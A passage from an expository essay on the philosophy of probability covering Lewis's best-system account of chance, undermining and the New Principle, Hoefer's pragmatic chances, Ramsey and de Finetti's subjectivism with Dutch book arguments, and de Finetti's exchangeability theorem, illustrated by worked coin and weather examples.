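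In *The Third Way on Objective Probability*, Hoefer (2007) accepts this idea of admissibility but sees no need to tie it to time. Lewis held that once a coin has landed, its chance of heads is 0 or 1. Hoefer replies that if you know yesterday's toss was fair but not how it landed, you should have credence 1/2 in heads, as you would for tomorrow's toss. He prefers to say that the chance of heads yesterday is still 1/2, and that people tend to have more inadmissible information about the past than about the future.

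### Why a subjectivist wanted chance

Lewis called himself a subjectivist because he regarded one kind of probability as "the measure of reasonable partial belief". He saw no reason for subjectivists to reject the other kind, chance, because people also have beliefs about chances, such as the chance that a tritium atom will decay within a year. He thought that science needs both concepts. He also wondered whether anyone but a subjectivist could understand chance, since what we know best about chance is how it should affect our credences.

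The Principal Principle matters for the agreement proposal because it can require two reasonable people to agree even if their initial credences differ widely. If both know the complete history of the world up to noon and the complete theory of how chances depend on history, the principle requires them to have the same credence in heads. Lewis therefore described chance as credence made objective, meaning the credence that any reasonable person would have given those facts.

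This is a kind of idealized agreement, but it doesn't explain chance, because the facts that the two people must know include a theory of chance. In 1980, Lewis considered whether the history could be enough by itself. If it were, all perfectly reasonable people who knew the whole past would have exactly the same credences about the future, and he found it hard to believe that reason leaves people so little freedom. He also found it hard to believe the alternative, that chances are something over and above all the particular events in the world.

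### Choosing the best system

Lewis hoped to defend a view he called Humean supervenience, after the Scottish philosopher David Hume. On this view, everything about the world depends on the arrangement of particular facts across space and time. If two worlds match in every particular fact, they must also match in their laws and chances. Basic propensities would break this rule, since two worlds could contain the same coin tosses with the same results and still have different chances. In Schwarz's story of God and the dial, Lewis would remove the dial, because God already settles the chances by choosing all the outcomes.

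In *Humean Supervenience Debugged* (1994), Lewis explained how outcomes could determine chances.

1. Start with all the systems of statements that could describe the world's history. Some of them include probabilities, such as a probability of decay for each kind of atom. What a system implies about events must be true. We can't yet require its probabilities to be true, because we haven't defined chance.
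2. Compare the systems for simplicity. A few general equations are simpler than a long list of facts.
3. Compare them for strength, which is how informative they are. A system is stronger if it covers more situations, either by implying what will happen or by giving probabilities for it.
4. Compare them for fit. The more probable a system makes the actual course of history, the better it fits.
5. The best system is the one with the best balance of the three. Its regularities are the laws of nature, and the probabilities in its laws are the chances.

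Suppose that people toss coins 10,000 times in the whole history of a world, and 5,013 tosses land heads, in no noticeable pattern. A list of all the results would be very informative but far too long. A system that left coins out would be simpler but would contain no information about them. A system that gave every toss a 0.9 probability of heads would be short and would cover all the tosses, but it would fit them very badly. The actual series is less probable on that system than on one that gives heads a probability of 1/2, by a factor with more than 2,000 digits.

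A probability of 0.5013 would fit best, but it makes the actual series only about 3% more probable than 1/2 does, which is very little to gain from a more complicated number. So the best system would presumably use 1/2, and the chance of heads would then differ from the frequency.

This freedom to depart from frequencies removes several objections to finite frequentism. A coin tossed an odd number of times can be fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even a very rare atom can have a chance of decaying, if a general law covers many kinds of atom and gives a value for this one. The group containing Hájek, the Eiffel Tower and a sandcastle no longer produces an unwanted chance, since a system that covered such groups would be much more complicated for little benefit.

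Fit needs a different definition if the tosses never end. Any system that treats the tosses as independent, with a fixed probability between 0 and 1, gives probability zero to each particular endless series, so all such systems would fit equally badly. The philosopher Adam Elga suggested asking instead whether the actual series is typical of those one would expect if the system were correct.

A different complaint is that the account confuses how we find out about chances with what chances are. *How to be Humean* credits Lewis with a roughly accurate description of how physicists choose a fundamental theory. But outcomes can mislead people about chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. Lewis can accept this for ten coin tosses among billions, because the other tosses help to determine the chance, but he can't accept it for the whole history of the world. Someone who believes in propensities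 thinks that the whole history could mislead us too, and the probabilities in Lewis's own best system seem to support that view.

### Ten heads in a row

A tiny world's whole history might consist of ten tosses of a coin, with five heads and five tails in no obvious order. The best system for that world gives heads an independent probability of 1/2 on every toss. Before the first toss, the chance of ten heads was therefore (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024.

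But if all ten tosses had landed heads, the best system would have been something like "every toss lands heads", and the chance of heads would have been 1. So ten heads had some chance of happening, but if it had happened, the chance of heads would never have been 1/2, which philosophers call undermining.

Someone who learns before the first toss that the chance of heads is 1/2 should, by the Principal Principle, have a credence of 1/1024 in ten heads. But if they accept the best-system account, they also know that the chance would not be 1/2 if the coin landed heads every time. They can therefore rule out ten heads, so their credence should be 0. This contradicts the Principal Principle's answer, though the difference is small.

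Lewis had seen this problem in 1980, when he rejected the idea that chances are whatever best fits the overall pattern of outcomes. He later called the problem the "big bad bug" in his philosophy. Trying to avoid it by calling information about chances inadmissible, since on this account such information reveals something about the future, would mean that the Principal Principle never applied.

### The New Principle

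The philosophers Ned Hall and Michael Thau proposed a different repair, which Lewis adopted in 1994. Let H be the history of the world so far, T the complete theory of chance, and P the chances at the time in question. The Principal Principle implies that

C(A given H and T) = P(A).

The New Principle replaces this with

C(A given H and T) = P(A given T).

Someone who knows the theory of chance should adopt the chance of A conditional on that theory being true, rather than the unconditional chance of A. In the tiny world, the chance of ten heads given that the chances are 1/2 is 0, so the contradiction disappears.

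To see the drawback, suppose for simplicity that the best system gives heads a chance of 1/2 if four, five or six of the ten tosses land heads, and only then. Of the 1,024 possible series, 672 meet this condition. So when the chance of heads is 1/2, the chance that it is 1/2 is only about 0.66. The original principle would require that figure to be 1, which is why Lewis concluded in 1980 that a true theory of chance could have no chance of being false.

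Suppose the first four tosses land heads. Someone who knows that the chance of heads is 1/2 can work out that at most two of the other six tosses will land heads. That leaves 22 ways for those six tosses to turn out, only 6 of which begin with heads. According to the New Principle, their credence that the fifth toss lands heads should therefore be 6/22, or about 0.27, although they know that the chance is 1/2 and nobody has told them any results in advance. Frequentists faced a more extreme version of this difficulty, because on their view someone who knew the chance could sometimes be certain of the remaining tosses.

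In a world with as many events as ours, the two principles lead to practically identical degrees of belief, because knowing the chances would rule out only enormous departures from them. The New Principle therefore changes little in practice, but the change matters more in theory because Lewis had introduced the original principle as capturing everything we know about chance. On the best-system account, the original principle is only approximately true, whereas a believer in basic propensities can keep it unchanged.

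Philosophers still disagree about whether the repair succeeds. Levinstein and Spencer count the New Principle's compatibility with Humean supervenience as a point in Lewis's favor. Finn (2014), in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, argues that Lewis misidentified the source of the problem and so failed to remove it. Vranas, in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, questions whether the original principle contradicts Humean supervenience at all. Giving up real chances may not help either. Briggs (2009), in *The big bad bug bites anti-realists about chance*, discusses two authors who tried to rescue Lewis's picture of the world this way, and argues that they face the same problem.

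Hoefer's simpler solution is to ignore the contradiction. It arises only if we apply the Principal Principle to events large enough to change what the best system is, and nobody needs to bet on the whole history of coin tossing. He concludes that chances are suitable guides only to fairly small parts of history. This seems reasonable if chance is for guiding people's expectations, but it means that some chances, such as the 1/1024 in the tiny world, should not guide anyone.

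### Whose standards of simplicity?

Which system counts as best depends on the standards used to judge it. If those standards are simply the ones that human beings happen to like, then the chance that a radium atom will decay depends partly on human psychology, a consequence Lewis wanted to avoid.

One difficulty is that a theory's simplicity depends on the language used to state it. We could shorten any theory to a single letter by defining that letter to stand for the whole theory. Lewis answered that we should compare theories in a language whose basic terms refer to natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. Abbreviations then have to be written out in full. Critics such as the philosopher Bas van Fraassen object to the assumption that there is an objective division between natural and unnatural properties.

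Even in a suitable language, somebody must decide how much fit to give up for a given gain in simplicity. Lewis admitted that this trade-off might depend partly on our psychology. He replied that this would do no harm if "nature is kind", meaning that one system is so far ahead of the others that it would win on any reasonable standard.

In the world with 5,013 heads, 1/2 is clearly the best choice for the coin's chance of heads, because hardly anyone would give up its simplicity to make the series 3% more probable. Suppose instead that 5,150 of the 10,000 tosses land heads. A probability of 0.515 then makes the series about 90 times as probable as 1/2 does. It is less clear whether that improvement justifies the more complicated number.

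The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that statistical methods such as the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria might help to settle such questions. Both criteria reward a model for fit and penalise it for each number adjusted to suit the data. Both are reasonable standards, but they give different chances here. On a logarithmic scale, 0.515 fits better than 1/2 by about 4.5. The Akaike penalty for the adjusted number is 1, so that criterion favours 0.515. The Bayesian penalty is about 4.6, so that criterion narrowly favours 1/2.

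The difference is small, though, and it shrinks as history gets longer. With a million tosses, the two criteria can differ about a fair coin only if the frequency of heads is within 0.2 percentage points of one half. Lewis's reply is therefore fairly convincing about the values of chances, at least for events that happen often. It is less convincing about which events the system should include. Physicists may want a summary in terms of particles and fields, while doctors want one that covers diseases, and it is hard to see how the pattern of events could determine which interest matters more.

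*Humean Chance* recommends making Lewis's theory less strictly objective by including regularities in human cognition among the facts that chances depend on. Hoefer goes further and deliberately builds human interests into his account.

### Chances for people who need them

Hoefer objects to Lewis's account because we don't know whether the best system of laws contains any probabilities. If it doesn't, Lewis must say there are no chances between 0 and 1, even in casinos. Hoefer finds this unacceptable because he thinks lotteries and card games obviously have objective probabilities, whatever the fundamental laws are.

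He therefore separates chances from laws. His best system contains only chances, and "best" means best for creatures like us. The system covers coins, diseases and trains as well as atoms. Simplicity means mainly that people can use the system and check it by observation, and strength means that it covers many kinds of events.

Not every frequency corresponds to a chance in this system. In Hoefer's example, the 09:37 train has a chance of being on time if its arrival times look random and follow a stable distribution over many months. If it is almost always late on Fridays and punctual on Mondays, and its record also drifts unpredictably over the years, then there is probably no such chance, although one could still calculate an overall frequency. A chance can also exist without a corresponding frequency. Each slot on a 43-slot roulette wheel has a chance of 1/43 even if nobody has ever built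 such a wheel, because on similar wheels with other numbers of slots the ball lands in each slot about equally often.

Hoefer's main argument for his account is that it shows why chances should guide credence. Suppose that coins land heads about half the time throughout history, without long stretches in which the frequency is very different. Two people guess the share of heads in many separate batches of 100 tosses. One always guesses 0.5 and the other 0.6. If the batches vary as much as those of a fair coin usually do, 0.5 will be closer in about four batches out of five, and 0.6 in about one in seven. In general, no other fixed guess does noticeably better than the chance over most of history. Hoefer extends this to single tosses by pointing out that having credence 0.5 throughout a batch means having credence 0.5 in each toss.

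This is more than a believer in basic propensities can offer, since propensities are compatible with any results. But the argument shows only that the strategy works at most times and places. To conclude that it will work here and now, we must assume that our situation is not one of the exceptions. This assumption is sensible, but it is very close to what the Principal Principle was supposed to justify.

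The argument is also weaker for rare events. Hoefer imagines that people spin the 43-slot wheel only 800 times in all of history and that the ball lands on 00 in 32 of those spins, or one in 25. In that case, neither 1/43 nor 1/25 is guaranteed to be the better guess for most runs of 50 spins.

Because Hoefer judges chances by their usefulness, he does not automatically prefer those based on physics. Suppose someone could calculate the train's chance of being late from the state of every particle at 06:00, and the answer was usually about 0.3, but over the whole of history the train is late only 15% of the time. Many philosophers would trust the physics, but Hoefer would use 0.15, because a system that fits the behaviour of particles very well might still fit that of trains badly.

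His chances are less successful at explaining why frequencies are stable. He grants that chances are products of events and so, in the deepest sense, do not explain those events. The mechanism of a roulette wheel can explain why each number comes up about equally often, but only if the small differences between spins are scattered in a random-looking way, which chance does not explain.

### How close this comes to agreement

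Suppose that well-informed people could see the whole history of the world and had to agree on a short summary of its frequencies. If one summary were clearly the best, they would all choose it, and it would be Lewis's best system. Lewis and a defender of the agreement proposal would then accept the same summary but disagree about what makes it correct. Lewis would say that people agree on it because it is the best, while the defender could say that calling it the best adds nothing to the fact that they would all choose it. If no summary were clearly the best, reasonable judges might choose different ones, and Lewis would find it hard to say which one gives the chances.

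Hoefer's account is even closer to idealized agreement, because the people who use the summary help determine what counts as a good one. A group with different needs could reasonably want a different system. But on his account, chances do not depend on what anyone actually believes. The arrivals of the 09:37 can follow a stable pattern even if no passenger has noticed it.

Both accounts therefore allow everyone alive to be wrong about the figure for radium, which would be impossible if chance were defined by actual agreement. The chance depends on all the radium atoms there will ever be, and people have observed only a few of them. This dependence on future outcomes also creates the problem of undermining. A theory that defined chance as what people would agree on after seeing every outcome would have the same problem, since after ten heads in the tiny world they would agree that the chance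 of heads was 1. A person who merely has credence 1/2 in heads on each toss, whatever the earlier results, can give ten heads a probability of 1/1024 without contradiction, because they do not claim that the outcomes of those tosses determine their present credence.

*Conditional Chance and Warranted Credence* identifies the chance of an event at a given time with the credence of a perfect reasoner who knows everything anyone could find out by then. Such a reasoner would know the past but not the future or the laws of nature, so chances do not rely on the future. On this view, the best-system account is most useful as a theory of how the reasoner should form expectations. If the evidence and the rules of good reasoning do not determine a single number, the event has no precise chance.

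This brings back Lewis's doubt about how tightly reason constrains our credences. If there is only one perfectly reasonable way to respond to evidence, all perfect reasoners with the same evidence will agree, and we can call what they agree on the chance. But if there are several, perfect reasoners may disagree even when they know the whole past, and each has only their own credence.

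## Personal probability: bets, coherence and frequency estimates

The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that evidence determines a single reasonable credence. He believed that there are logical relations of probability between statements and that people can perceive them. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey replied in 1926 that he perceived no such relations. As Gillies recounts in *The subjective theory*, Ramsey suspected that nobody else perceived them either, since people agreed so little about what they were.

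Ramsey proposed instead that a probability is a particular person's credence. On this view, two perfectly reasonable people can have the same evidence and different credences in rain tomorrow. De Finetti reached the same idea independently in Italy. He had worked out his theory by April 1928 and published before Ramsey, in 1930. Ramsey died that year, and his paper appeared in 1931.

### Putting a price on a belief

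A theory of this kind needs a way to measure credence. Ramsey measured a belief by how far the person is prepared to act on it. He considered using the strength of the feeling that accompanies a belief, but rejected this because people often feel nothing about the things they are surest of. Someone who eats a slice of bread, for example, shows by their action that they are very confident it isn't poisonous. Ramsey took betting as his model. He thought that "all our lives we are in a sense betting", since anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run.

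In *Subjective Probability*, Jeffrey (2004) describes such bets as tickets. Suppose a ticket is worth $10 if there was once life on Mars and nothing if there wasn't. If you think $1 is the fair price, your credence in life on Mars is 0.1. In general, your credence in a statement is the price you consider fair for a ticket that is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

To find this price, a psychologist asks someone to name it and only then decides how many tickets to trade and whether the person must buy or sell them. The order matters because someone who expected to buy would name a price that was too low, and someone who expected to sell would name one that was too high.

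The stakes should be small, so that nobody fears ruin, but Ramsey worried that people wouldn't bother to think about such small sums. He preferred to measure stakes in utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. Gillies thinks moderate sums of money work well enough, and he dismisses as pure fantasy Ramsey's method of measuring utility, which involves ranking all possible courses of the world. De Finetti had his students and the porter name prices for the results of Italian football matches, and the porter, who knew more about football, nearly always did best.

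### A sure loss

Suppose someone thinks 0.60 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and 0.50 is a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it does not. They buy both for 1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they lose 0.10 whatever the weather. If their prices were 0.40 and 0.50, they could sell both tickets for 0.90 but would have to pay out 1, again losing 0.10. They are safe from both kinds of loss only if their prices add up to 1.

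A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. A person's credences are coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against the person at the prices they have named. According to the Ramsey–de Finetti theorem, credences are coherent if and only if they obey the rules of probability.

The rain tickets illustrate one half of the theorem, that breaking the rules exposes a person to a sure loss. The other half is that obeying them gives complete protection. Suppose the prices are 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain, and the psychologist trades any number of each ticket. Let G be the psychologist's gain if it rains and H the gain if it doesn't. Each ticket trades at its expected value, so the psychologist's expected gain, by the person's own credences, is zero:

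0.6 × G + 0.4 × H = 0.

If G and H were both positive, the left-hand side would be positive too. So the psychologist cannot win in both cases.

The theorem also covers conditional probability. Kolmogorov defined this as a ratio, but de Finetti treated it as the price of a conditional bet, which the two sides call off if the condition fails. The ratio rule then needs a proof. Suppose someone's prices are 0.50 for rain, 0.20 for rain and wind together, and 0.60 for wind on condition that it rains. By the ratio rule, the last price should be 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. Three trades turn this mistake into a sure loss:

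| The person's trades | No rain | Rain, no wind | Rain and wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a conditional ticket on wind for 0.60 | 0 (refund) | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Buys six-tenths of a rain ticket for 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Sells a ticket on rain and wind for 0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 | −0.80 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to people who will buy or sell tickets at the same price, in any combination that someone else chooses. Few people would accept these terms. Many would pay at most 0.40 for the rain ticket and sell it for no less than 0.60. De Finetti accepted that exact credences are a fiction, but he thought the fiction useful as long as people remember that their conclusions are only approximate.

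People can also refuse to bet. The philosopher Henry Kyburg argued that ordinary deductive logic is enough to avoid a Dutch book. Someone who has bought the rain ticket for 0.60 can see that buying the other for 0.50 would guarantee a loss, so they can decline it, although their credences still add up to 1.10. Hájek points out that incoherent prices can guarantee a profit if someone else offers to buy both tickets for 1.10. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, replies that a coherent person could accept that offer too.

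Jeffrey has a better answer to Kyburg. He regards the sure loss as a dramatic way of showing an inconsistency. The two rain tickets together are worth 1 in any weather, so someone who values them at 1.10 is putting two values on the same thing. This is a fault in their opinions even if nobody exploits it. The argument still assumes that a pair of tickets is worth the sum of their separate values, which is reasonable for small amounts of money but not a truth of logic.

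De Finetti came to distrust bets for another reason. Betting against someone is a game, and a player who suspects that the other knows more may name a price that differs from their own credence. In his later work he preferred a penalty based on a rule by the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Each person announces a credence for every event. The penalty is the square of that credence's difference from 1 if the event happens, or from 0 if it doesn't.

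Someone who announces 0.60 for rain and 0.50 for no rain has a total penalty of 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't. Announcing 0.55 and 0.45 would reduce these to 0.405 and 0.605, so the original credences do worse whether or not it rains. On this version, credences are coherent if no alternative is certain to do better. The argument leads to the same rules of probability without a bookmaker, although it assumes that people want to minimise their expected penalty.

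Even people who want to be coherent may not notice when they fail. Suppes gives an example in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, which we can restate using the weather in three towns. A forecaster gives probability 0.8 to the first and second towns having the same weather, both wet or both dry, 0.85 to the second and third, and 0.625 to the first and third. The first and third towns can differ only if one of them differs from the second, which has a probability of at most 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35. They must therefore match with a probability of at least 0.65, so the forecaster's 0.625 is too low. Suppes doubts that anyone can seriously be required to prove their credences coherent in much more complicated problems.

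### What de Finetti denied

De Finetti wrote in 1931 that "objective probability never exists", which he later shortened to his famous slogan. Dawid (2018), in *Bruno de Finetti’s Objectivity*, explains that de Finetti considered probability a feature of a person's description of the world. On this view, if one forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.7, they have different opinions about rain rather than rival guesses about an unknown number.

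His argument was partly about meaning. Physicists thought it was obvious what it meant for two distant events to be simultaneous until Einstein asked how anyone could check. De Finetti applied the same standard to probability. We can check whether it rained, and we can find out what price someone puts on a rain ticket. But no observation can establish that the chance of rain was 0.6, because that chance is compatible with both rain and dry weather. Even a long series of observations would not establish it.

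This standard is too strict if it treats every claim we cannot conclusively verify as meaningless. Few philosophers now accept such a rule, and it would threaten much of physics. But a personalist can make the weaker claim that credences and frequencies do everything chances were supposed to do. The agreement proposal also needs this claim.

Denying chance does not require accepting determinism. Suppes notes that de Finetti strongly opposed determinism but also thought the choice between determinism and indeterminism was undecidable. A personalist can therefore accept that nothing settles in advance when a radium atom will decay, and still hold that the probability of 0.0004 is somebody's credence.

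Ramsey was more willing to compromise. In *Truth and Probability*, he granted that a frequency interpretation might be the most useful one for science, especially in statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of large numbers of molecules. He added that this concession was temporary and not his real opinion.

### From credences to expected frequencies

Coherence alone requires a forecaster's estimate of how often an event will occur to equal the average of their credences. Suppose a forecaster's credence in rain is 0.9 for Friday, 0.6 for Saturday and 0.3 for Sunday, and that for each day there is a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. The forecaster's fair prices for the tickets are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30, so the three together are worth 1.80. Since the tickets together pay 1 for each wet day, the forecaster must expect 1.8 wet days out of three, a frequency of 0.6.

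The same reasoning works for any number of events, n. Let X₁ be 1 if the first event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let p₁ be the person's credence that it will happen. The expected value of X₁ is (1 × p₁) + (0 × (1 − p₁)), which is p₁. The same holds for the other events. The relative frequency is (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ)/n, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

expected relative frequency = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.

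The expected relative frequency equals the average credence, but it need not be a frequency that could actually occur. For example, the expected frequency of wet days over three days can be 60%, although the actual frequency can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The derivation does not require the events to be independent. Suppose one forecaster treats the three days as independent. Another has the same credence for each day but is certain that Saturday will be wet only if Friday is, and Sunday only if Saturday is. Their credences in each number of wet days are quite different:

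| Number of wet days | Independent days | Each wet day needs the one before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.504 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.162 | 0.3 |
| Expected frequency | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If someone judges all the events equally probable, their average credence equals their credence in each one. A physicist who assigns each of a million radium atoms a 0.0004 probability of decaying within a year must expect 400 decays. Conversely, a physicist who expects 400 decays and considers the atoms equally likely to decay must have a credence of 0.0004 for each. Even if one physicist believes in chances and the other follows de Finetti, they can agree on the frequency estimate and on the probability for each atom, and accept the same bets.

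The identity also lets you use known frequencies to set your credences. If you know that 30 of 100 lottery tickets will win, and you judge all the tickets equally likely to win, your credence that any particular ticket will win must be 0.3. In *Subjective Probability*, Jeffrey accepts that statistics are one of the main influences on people's credences, and he calls this "the truth in frequentism".

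However, deciding which cases to treat as equally probable requires judgment. Jeffrey illustrates this with the invented word "goy", which means a girl born before the twenty-second century or a boy born after it begins. So far, the girls and the goys are the same children, about 49% of recorded births. Someone who copied these statistics would have a credence of 0.49 that the first child of the twenty-second century will be a girl, and 0.49 that it will be a goy. But that child will be a goy only if it is a boy, so the two credences should add up to 1. Everyone would ignore the statistics for goys, but doing so is still a judgment that doesn't come from the statistics.

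Two forecasters can also agree on a frequency estimate while disagreeing widely about individual cases. Suppose another forecaster's credences for the three days are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is again 0.6, but the two forecasters disagree about every day. One would tell a couple planning an outdoor wedding on Sunday that the probability of rain is 0.3, and the other would tell them it is 0.9.

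People who agree on the probability of each individual event may still differ in how they would respond to evidence. Suppose one observer thinks a coin is fair, while another is certain that it has either two heads or two tails and considers these equally likely. Both have a credence of 0.5 in heads for every toss, and both estimate the frequency of heads at 0.5. If the first toss lands heads, the first observer still has a credence of 0.5 in heads on the next toss, but the second is now certain of it. For agreement to replace chance, people must therefore agree on what they would expect after various results as well as on what they expect now.

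### Does coherence allow too much?

Coherence restricts how credences fit together but hardly restricts any single credence. Someone can coherently have a credence of 0.99 that the sun will not rise tomorrow, as long as their credence that it will is 0.01. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 900 times in 1,000 tosses can be almost certain that the next toss will land tails, if their prior was strange enough. Hájek complains that de Finetti's theory allows states of belief "that we would normally call crazy", and Kyburg made a similar criticism in 1970. The statistician Ronald Fisher thought probabilities that merely measured psychological tendencies were useless to science.

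Dawid answers that de Finetti rejected objective probability but not objectivity. A person's probabilities should still take full account of what they know and aim to describe the world well. De Finetti wrote that every probability has an objective component, the known evidence, and a subjective one, the person's opinion about unknown facts given that evidence. He was also happy to let comparisons of earlier probabilities with actual events influence his later judgments, although he held that no fact could prove a belief right or wrong.

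Berkovitz argues that rigorous reasoning from evidence is as much a part of de Finetti's theory as coherence, and arguably more important. On his reading, de Finetti treats probabilities as tools for coping with uncertainty, and coherent credences can be very poor tools. De Finetti warned people not to choose numbers carelessly on the grounds that they are "only" subjective, or to use a standard procedure to avoid thinking. He advised them to consider every aspect of a problem, compare it with other situations and look for the reasons behind other people's opinions. He also allowed them to change their priors if they had judged carelessly.

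This convincingly defends de Finetti against the charge that he didn't care which credences people had. It is less successful against Kyburg and Hájek, because Berkovitz also reports that de Finetti considered coherence the only universal requirement. So a person could follow all his advice and still reach a bizarre conclusion without breaking any rule. Suppes, who admired de Finetti, thought that coherence was too weak a constraint on scientists and that their priors should rest on serious past experience.

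Coherence is comparable to logical consistency. A set of beliefs can be consistent and still absurd, but this is no objection to logic. Something other than coherence must therefore explain why informed people so often agree, and why their agreement deserves more respect than a shared delusion.

De Finetti (1951), in *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, gave up the search for a single rational prior. He rejected equal probabilities as a neutral starting point, because not knowing the temperature is different from believing that it is zero degrees. He suggested that statisticians look instead for decisions that people with different priors can all accept. In his terms, one decision rule is better than another for a group if every member, given their own credences, expects to lose less by following it.

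For example, suppose that accepting a defective batch of goods costs a company £100, and so does rejecting a good one. Without a test, an inspector whose credence that a batch is defective is 0.1 would accept it, with an expected loss of £10. Another, whose credence is 0.8, would reject it, with an expected loss of £20. If a conclusive test costs £5, both would rather pay for it. But an equally coherent inspector whose credence is 0.01 would not, because accepting the batch untested has an expected loss of only £1.

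## How symmetric beliefs imitate an unknown chance

Some probabilities hardly seem to be matters of opinion. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies gives the examples of a carefully balanced die that has shown each face about equally often and a uranium isotope whose probability of decaying within a year can be worked out from physics textbooks. Ramsey was willing to accept a second kind of probability for such cases, but de Finetti was not, so he had to explain what people are doing when they try to find out an unknown probability.

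His explanation relies on exchangeability, a symmetry in what people believe about a series of trials.

### When order does not matter

A person's credences about a series of trials are exchangeable if the person considers every ordering of the same outcomes equally probable. For three tosses of a coin, this means having equal credence in heads-heads-tails (HHT), HTH and THH, and equal credence in HTT, THT and TTH. The probability of a series may depend only on how many heads it contains.

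When each toss has the same probability, independence is a stronger condition than symmetry. A person treats tosses as independent if learning the results of some never changes their credence in the others. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair still has a credence of 1/2 in heads on the next toss after a hundred heads in a row. Herrmann, ben_levinstein and Mohseni (2025) point out in *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* that people don't usually reason this way. Someone who draws mostly red marbles from an urn comes to expect more red ones.

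Exchangeable credences allow this kind of learning. *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) describes a coin that has a probability of heads of either 75% or 25% on every toss, with the two possibilities equally likely. Someone who believes this has a credence of 1/2 in heads on the first toss. Their credence in HHT is

(1/2 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25) + (1/2 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.094.

HTH and THH have the same probability because they involve the same multiplications in a different order. But the tosses are not independent for this person. If the first toss lands heads, the 75% hypothesis becomes three times as probable as the other, and their credence in heads on the second toss rises to 0.625. After three heads in a row, their credence in heads on the next toss is about 0.73.

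Uncertainty about a fixed chance makes a person's credences exchangeable. De Finetti proved the more surprising converse, that exchangeable credences always look like uncertainty about a fixed chance.

### De Finetti's representation theorem

Suppose that someone's credences about a coin are exchangeable for series of every length. The theorem states that there is exactly one way to distribute weight over the numbers from 0 to 1 so that, for any particular series with h heads and t tails,

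P(series) = ∫₀¹ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dμ(θ).

Here θ behaves like the unknown chance of heads. If the tosses were independent and each had probability θ of landing heads, the series would have probability θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ. The formula averages this probability over all values of θ, with weights given by the distribution μ. In the example above, μ puts half the weight on 0.75 and half on 0.25.

Statisticians call such an average a mixture of independent trials. A person with exchangeable credences expects exactly what they would if they thought the tosses had a fixed but unknown chance of heads. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, trace the theorem to the 1930s and note that Hewitt and Savage later extended it far beyond trials with two outcomes.

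Schwarz sketches a proof that uses an urn. Suppose we want to find a person's credence that the first three of N tosses will land HHT. Imagine first that they learn that exactly half of the N tosses land heads, but not which ones. Since their credences are exchangeable, they consider every arrangement of those heads equally probable. For them, the first three tosses are like three balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, half of them marked "heads".

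If the urn holds four balls, the probability of HHT is 2/4 × 1/3 × 2/2, or about 0.167. With ten balls it is 5/10 × 4/9 × 5/8, or about 0.139, and with a hundred it is about 0.126. Taking a ball or two out of a large urn hardly changes the proportions of the balls left, so as N grows, the probability approaches 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125, the probability of HHT in independent tosses of a fair coin.

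The person doesn't actually know how many of the N tosses will land heads, so their credence in HHT is an average over all possible urns, weighted by their credence in each. As N grows, drawing from each urn becomes more like tossing a coin with a fixed chance of heads, and the weights converge to μ.

The proof shows that μ, which looks like an opinion about a hidden chance, is the limit of the person's credences about the frequency of heads in longer and longer series. This suits a personalist, because anyone can count the frequency in a finite series.

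### An even spread of weight

In the simplest example, μ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone with these credences considers every possible number of heads equally probable, however many tosses there are. Their credence in heads on the first toss is the average of θ, which is 1/2. Their credence in heads on both of the first two tosses is the average of θ², which is 1/3. Dividing 1/3 by 1/2 gives a credence of 2/3 that the second toss will land heads if the first does.

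For HHT, the formula gives the average of θ²(1 − θ), which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. We can check this one toss at a time, because with an even spread, a person who has seen h heads in n tosses has a credence of (h + 1)/(n + 2) in heads on the next toss.

| Series | First toss | Second toss | Third toss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHT | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| HTH | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
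| THH | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

The person learns different things along the way but assigns each ordering the same probability. After 86 heads in 100 tosses, their credence in another head is 87/102, or about 0.85. Someone who was certain from the start that the coin was fair would still say 0.5. That person's credences are exchangeable too, but their μ puts all its weight on 1/2.

*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) notes that spreading weight evenly and continuously over the possible chances gives probability 0 to the hypothesis that every trial in an endless series will have the same outcome. After 1,000 heads in a row, our observer is almost certain that the next toss will land heads. But their credence that the next 1,000 tosses will all land heads is only about 1/2, and their credence that tails will never come up is 0. Someone who thinks a coin might be two-headed should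 put some weight on its chance of heads being exactly 1.

### Doing without the chance

The observer of Schwarz's dial began with equal credence in a 0.5 chance of heads and a 0.8 chance of heads. After eight heads and two tails, they were about 87% confident that the chance was 0.8. Their credence in heads on the next toss should then be (0.87 × 0.8) + (0.13 × 0.5), or about 0.76.

A personalist can reach the same figure without mentioning chances. Before the tosses, the observer had a credence of about 0.00384 in that exact series and about 0.00293 in that series followed by another head. Dividing the second credence by the first gives 0.76. The same calculation works after any other results, so a believer in chance and a personalist who start with the same credences about outcomes will always make the same predictions and accept the same bets on the tosses.

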